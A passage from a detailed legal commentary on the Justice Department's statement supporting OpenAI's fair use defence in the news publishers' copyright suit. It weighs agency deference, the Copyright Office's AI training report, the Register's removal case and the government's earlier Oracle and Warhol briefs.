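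Competition between AI developers is harder to fit into the fair use analysis. The department can cite *Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court worried that enforcing Oracle's copyright would put a "lock" on new programs and give Oracle the only key. But the Court was concerned about one owner controlling what other programmers could create, while the department fears that thousands of owners will charge prices some developers can't pay, which is a more ordinary effect of property rights. Stein could give the effect on competition some weight as part of the public benefit of training, but he would need evidence about small developers' costs, and the filing contains no estimate of them.

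The national security argument is the least relevant to fair use. None of the four fair use factors concerns it, and a trial judge is poorly equipped to predict how a copyright ruling would affect the balance of power with China. If Congress thinks the danger is serious, it can pass a copyright exception for AI training, with or without payment to copyright holders.

Congress could also create a compulsory licence, which would let anyone use a work by paying a set fee. It created one for recorded songs in 1909, partly because it feared that one company would monopolise the music for player pianos. A scheme for AI training could charge small developers less and pay the money into a common fund, which would answer most of the oligopoly argument and some of Sag's. Stein can't order such a scheme, because he can only decide whether OpenAI needed permission and must leave the price to the parties.

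The publishers' trade groups, like the department, want Congress to settle the policy questions that are awkward for their own side. They quote Chhabria, who called the fear that paying for books would halt AI development "ridiculous" because companies that really need the works "will figure out a way" to pay for them. The groups say that if there are reasons the companies shouldn't have to pay, Congress should make that decision. Chhabria's remark is persuasive about Meta, but much less so about a developer with $50 million.

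## How much weight the filing deserves

The department gave Stein no figures to support its claims about competition and security, so on those points it is largely asking him to trust the government's judgment. He is legally free to ignore the filing, as even Sag, who hopes he will follow it, accepts.

Stein could still agree with the department for other reasons. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of a statute because the agency knows the field, and any brief can persuade a judge if its arguments are good.

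### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept a reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it, even if the judge preferred another. The Supreme Court overturned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still respect an agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), but how much depends on how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned and whether its position has been consistent.

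The department used *Loper Bright* against the US Copyright Office, which had endorsed the market dilution theory in 2025. Sag describes a footnote in which the department's lawyers called the reasoning of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, "threadbare" and said it warranted no deference.

They were right about deference, though they hardly needed *Loper Bright* to show it, because Copyright Office reports had long carried only the weight of their reasoning in New York. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about a cable company that recorded programmes for its customers, the Second Circuit applied *Skidmore* to an earlier report from the office and rejected its reading of the statute as unpersuasive.

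Under the same rule, the department has even less claim to deference than the Copyright Office. The office has a duty under 17 U.S.C. § 701 to give the courts "information and assistance" on copyright. The department prosecutes criminal infringement, but Congress never put it in charge of interpreting fair use. The Supreme Court also refused to defer to an agency's "convenient litigating position" in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), and that description appears to fit a brief written for one lawsuit.

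The department can answer that it was offering arguments and didn't need deference. That answer is stronger for the pages on legal doctrine, which Stein can check against the cases, than for the opening pages on national security, where he has only the government's prediction.

In *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004), Maria Altmann sued Austria to recover Gustav Klimt paintings that the Nazis had taken from her family. The US government argued that a statute on foreign states' immunity didn't cover events that old. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that the government's views on what a statute means "merit no special deference", but that its judgment on a particular question of foreign policy might. By analogy, Stein could give some weight to the department's view of what AI means for national security, but he would owe it no deference on whether training is transformative.

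### What the Copyright Office concluded

The US Copyright Office released its report on AI training on 9 May 2025. The report is 108 pages long and nonbinding, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025). It is still only a "pre-publication" version. Even so, it immediately gave authors suing AI companies a detailed answer to the fair use defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Point to Copyright Office AI Analysis to Bolster Suits* (2025).

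The office declined to say whether training is generally fair or unfair. By Lowenstein Sandler's summary, it concluded that noncommercial research that doesn't let anyone reproduce the works is likely to be fair use. Copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content, when licences are reasonably available, is unlikely to be. Cases in between depend on where the developer got the works, what the model is for, how well the developer controls its outputs and whether the developer could have bought a licence.

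OpenAI falls somewhere in the middle. Its product is commercial, and publishers were selling licences by the time it trained the later models. But it took most of the news articles from the open web, and its controls on regurgitation are fairly effective. The LibGen books put it closer to the unfavourable end in the authors' case. Applying the report therefore wouldn't decide either case, but Stein would have to consider more evidence than the department wants him to.

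Lowenstein Sandler calls the department's position a "sea change" from the report, but the office also thought that training on a large, varied dataset would often be transformative. The two differ mainly in method. The office treated piracy, outputs and licensing as evidence about whether the training was fair, while the department set them aside as separate issues.

"Threadbare" is a largely fair description of the report's discussion of dilution, because the office cited little law for the idea and admitted it was new. But dilution takes up only a small part of the report. The office began its study in 2023 and received more than 10,000 public comments, and much of the report covers how models learn, what safeguards can do and how licensing works. By the *Skidmore* standard of thoroughness, the report does far better than a 19-page brief prepared without public comment.

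### The Register's removal case

The department also mentioned in its footnote that the Register, Shira Perlmutter, is challenging her removal. President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The Copyright Office released its report the next day, and the administration dismissed Perlmutter the day after that. Trump named Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, as Acting Librarian.

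The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that supports Perlmutter, says on its page *Perlmutter v. Blanche* that the administration was "seemingly punishing" her for the report. The timing fits, but Hayden had already lost her job when the report came out. The administration may therefore have been replacing the library's leaders anyway, and the office may have hurried the report out because its staff expected Perlmutter to go next.

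Perlmutter argues that only the Librarian can remove a Register and that Blanche wasn't lawfully serving as Librarian, according to *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction*, a notice from her lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson. A trial judge refused to reinstate her while she sued, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered the administration to let her keep working during the case, citing a "genuinely extraordinary situation".

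On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order. As IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) explains, the justices said they weren't ruling on the merits. A day earlier they had decided two cases about protection from dismissal, with different results. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, they held that Congress can't protect Federal Trade Commission members from dismissal, because principal officers who exercise executive power must answer to the president. In *Trump v. Cook*, they let a Federal Reserve governor keep her legal protection because of the central bank's unusual history.

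The dispute is now back in the D.C. Circuit. In September, Joseph Morelle and Jamie Raskin, two senior House Democrats, filed a brief arguing that Congress created the Register as a legislative officer under the Librarian's control. The administration replied around the start of October that *Cook* doesn't entitle Perlmutter to stay in office, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. Separately, a bill the House passed on 8 June would have a bipartisan congressional commission appoint the Librarian and end the Librarian's authority over the Copyright Office.

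If Perlmutter stays, her office could publish a final version of the report, which would give plaintiffs more support, as Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* points out. If she loses, a new Register could withdraw the report. Neither outcome would change the quality of the report's reasoning, so the department's reference to her lawsuit shouldn't affect how Stein reads it. The department is also not neutral about the Register, since its lawyers are defending her removal in another court.

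### The request for "no weight at all"

The news plaintiffs answered the government on 28 September. PayAuthors reports that they asked Stein to give the statement "no weight at all", and summarises their main reasons:

- The department filed before the summary judgment motions, so it hadn't seen the parties' evidence.
- It didn't engage with the Copyright Office's report, including the part on pirate sites.
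- It departed from a White House policy paper of March 2026 that encouraged licensing.
- Stein has to decide fair use for himself on the record.

Their complaint about timing is sound. The government had no deadline, so it could have waited a few weeks and read the public versions of the briefs. This matters more for some arguments than others. Copilot's click-through rates wouldn't help to decide whether a novel that copies nothing can harm another novel in the legal sense, because that is a question of law. But the department also told Stein that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". It couldn't have compared the two properly without knowing the plaintiffs' evidence of harm.

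The complaint that the department left out parts of the Copyright Office's report is about half right. The department could reasonably omit the discussion of pirate sites, because it didn't defend piracy. Its other omissions are harder to excuse. The office had explained at length why it thought models absorb expression. The department asserted that they learn "statistical patterns" but, as far as the published accounts show, didn't address the office's explanation.

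The last reason is correct, but it would apply to every outside brief. It is a reason for Stein to check the department's arguments, which he can do without dismissing them.

### What the White House wrote

The claim that the department departed from White House policy is the weakest. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations to Congress, states that the administration believes training "does not violate copyright laws". It acknowledges that others disagree and "supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". Revera paraphrases the administration's view as being that training doesn't "in and of itself" violate the law, but the White House didn't include that qualification.

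The department took the same view of training. Filing a brief also leaves the decision to the courts, though publishers might fairly have taken the White House's wording to mean that the government would stay out of it.

The White House was more reserved about licensing than the plaintiffs suggest. It told Congress to "consider enabling" systems through which copyright owners could bargain with AI companies as a group. Without legislation, owners who agreed on a price together might break antitrust law. But the White House added that such legislation "should not address when or whether such licensing is required", so its recommendation does not imply that OpenAI needed a license.

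If Stein accepted the department's argument, however, AI companies wouldn't need permission to train on publishers' work, and a group of publishers would have much less to sell. They could still charge for access to their archives, for delivering articles in a convenient form or for the right to display text in answers, but the White House's proposal would be worth much more to them if they also had the right to refuse training.

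The two documents are less consistent on the role of Congress. The department told Stein that if AI calls for new copyright principles, Congress should write them. The White House told Congress not to take any action that would affect how judges decide whether training is fair use. If both followed this advice, Stein and Congress would each be waiting for the other. The administration might reply that it wants courts to apply existing law first and Congress to fill any gaps later, and the White House did ask Congress to monitor the rulings for that purpose. But in the meantime, neither would consider a new rule on dilution.

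The administration's general position has at least been consistent. Revera traces it through executive orders of January 2025 and June 2026, and adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was urging other G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work at about the time of the filing. Stein can be confident that the statement represents what the administration wants, but a consistent policy doesn't show that the administration has read the Copyright Act correctly.

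### Who knew about it

Unnamed sources told Fischer and Flynn that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Both agencies declined to comment, and the Justice Department didn't respond. The Patent and Trademark Office advises the president on intellectual property, so one would expect the department to have consulted it. Copyright Office lawyers usually help prepare the government's Supreme Court briefs on copyright.

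The Patent and Trademark Office may well support the filing despite the surprise. But if the sources are right, the Justice Department wrote about a technical area of law without consulting the government's own specialists, which weakens any suggestion that the filing represents the considered view of the whole government.

No career antitrust lawyers signed the filing, which matters mainly for its argument that licence fees would create an oligopoly. The Antitrust Division has economists who study that kind of question, and nothing in the filing suggests that the department asked them. Their absence matters less for the rest of the filing, because copyright isn't antitrust lawyers' field and one of the three signers, Brett Shumate, runs the department's Civil Division, which handles copyright cases.

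Fischer and Flynn see a pattern of the administration intervening in lawsuits that involve the media. In the same month, the department supported Paramount Skydance in a dispute with state attorneys general over its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. In 2025 it backed an antitrust claim by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, against several news organisations. Readers may reasonably wonder whether hostility to the Times played a part in the filing, especially given the phrase "old mainstream media companies". But Stein can't do much with that suspicion, because the department's motive doesn't affect whether its argument about *Google Books* is sound.

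### The government's briefs in *Oracle* and *Warhol*

The department now relies heavily on two Supreme Court decisions in which the government itself took part. It supported the copyright owner both times.

In *Google v. Oracle*, the first Trump administration filed a brief supporting Oracle in February 2020. It argued that no reasonable jury could have found Google's copying fair, because Google had put Oracle's code word for word into a competing commercial product, where the code served the same function. The Court ruled for Google, and the department now cites that ruling in OpenAI's favour.

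This is less inconsistent than it looks. The government lost at the Supreme Court, so its lawyers now have to argue from the Court's ruling. They can also argue that the facts differ, since their 2020 objection to copying material into a rival product would apply to ChatGPT only when it reproduces text it was trained on.

The government's attitude has changed considerably since 2020. Back then, it supported an appeals court that had counted Oracle's lost licensing opportunities as harm, and it considered Google's profits and competition with Oracle important. In 2026 it told Stein that OpenAI's commercial motive should count for little and described licence fees for training as subsidies. The government could defend both positions by saying that training is much more transformative than what Google did, but Stein has to decide whether that is true.

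The Biden administration filed a brief supporting Goldsmith in *Warhol* in 2022. It asked the justices to judge only the Warhol foundation's licence to Condé Nast and leave aside whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits, which the Court did. The department takes the same approach in arguing that training and output are separate uses, so the government has been consistent on this point, although it now supports the copier rather than the copyright owner.

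The rest of the *Warhol* brief is less helpful to OpenAI. The government also argued that someone who borrows from a work should have a reason to borrow from that particular work, and that the foundation had shown none. OpenAI has no such reason for copying any one article, though the department could say that OpenAI needs one only if ChatGPT and the Times serve similar purposes.

So the three positions can be reconciled if training has a purpose very different from a newspaper's. A judge who doubted that would find the government's earlier briefs more useful to the Times than to OpenAI. Under *Skidmore*, a change of position is a reason to give an agency's view less respect. The Supreme Court also doesn't always follow the government in fair use cases, since it accepted one of the two earlier briefs and rejected the other.

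### The case since September

ROSS Intelligence, the legal search company, was the first to try using the filing in another case. Within three days, it sent the filing to the Third Circuit in a letter under Rule 28(j), which lets a party point out new authorities after briefing has ended. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States' Statement of Interest* (2026) reported the letter on 4 September and predicted that other AI companies would do the same. The blog's author had joined a brief supporting ROSS. Law360 reported that Thomson Reuters objected on 10 September. ROSS lost its appeal on 29 September.

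The department wasn't writing about search tools like ROSS's, so the loss doesn't mean that the judges considered the government's reasoning and rejected it. But the episode shows that a government brief filed late in a case may not affect the result.

OpenAI has used the filing mostly in public. On 30 October it published a post called "Fair use benefits everyone", which quotes 20 submissions and ends with the government's. Rijo notes that the post doesn't mention any brief filed for the news plaintiffs or give the total number of briefs. The post includes Sag among the people it quotes, though his brief supports neither party.

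Of the 56 amicus briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs and only 19 support the companies. Kang thinks 56 is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Hendrix lists the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the film-maker Ken Burns and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica among the plaintiffs' backers. The companies' supporters include library associations, the image generator Midjourney and two former members of Congress, the Republican Rick Santorum and the Democrat Rick Boucher.

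The totals mainly reflect who has money or principle at stake and can afford a lawyer, so Stein shouldn't treat 29 to 19 as a vote. But they make it harder to present the department's view as the public interest and the plaintiffs' view as a private interest, because librarians and newsrooms are on opposite sides and both claim to speak for readers.

On 23 October the news plaintiffs opposed OpenAI and Microsoft's motions, arguing that the companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Reply briefs were due on 6 November, the day Stein accepted the amicus briefs. He had set no hearing date when Revera described the schedule in September, and in mid-November Hendrix still expected him to take up the fair use question "soon".

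Whoever loses will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, where the government can file another brief. By then the government will have the trial record and Stein's reasons, and it will have had time to consult the Copyright Office.
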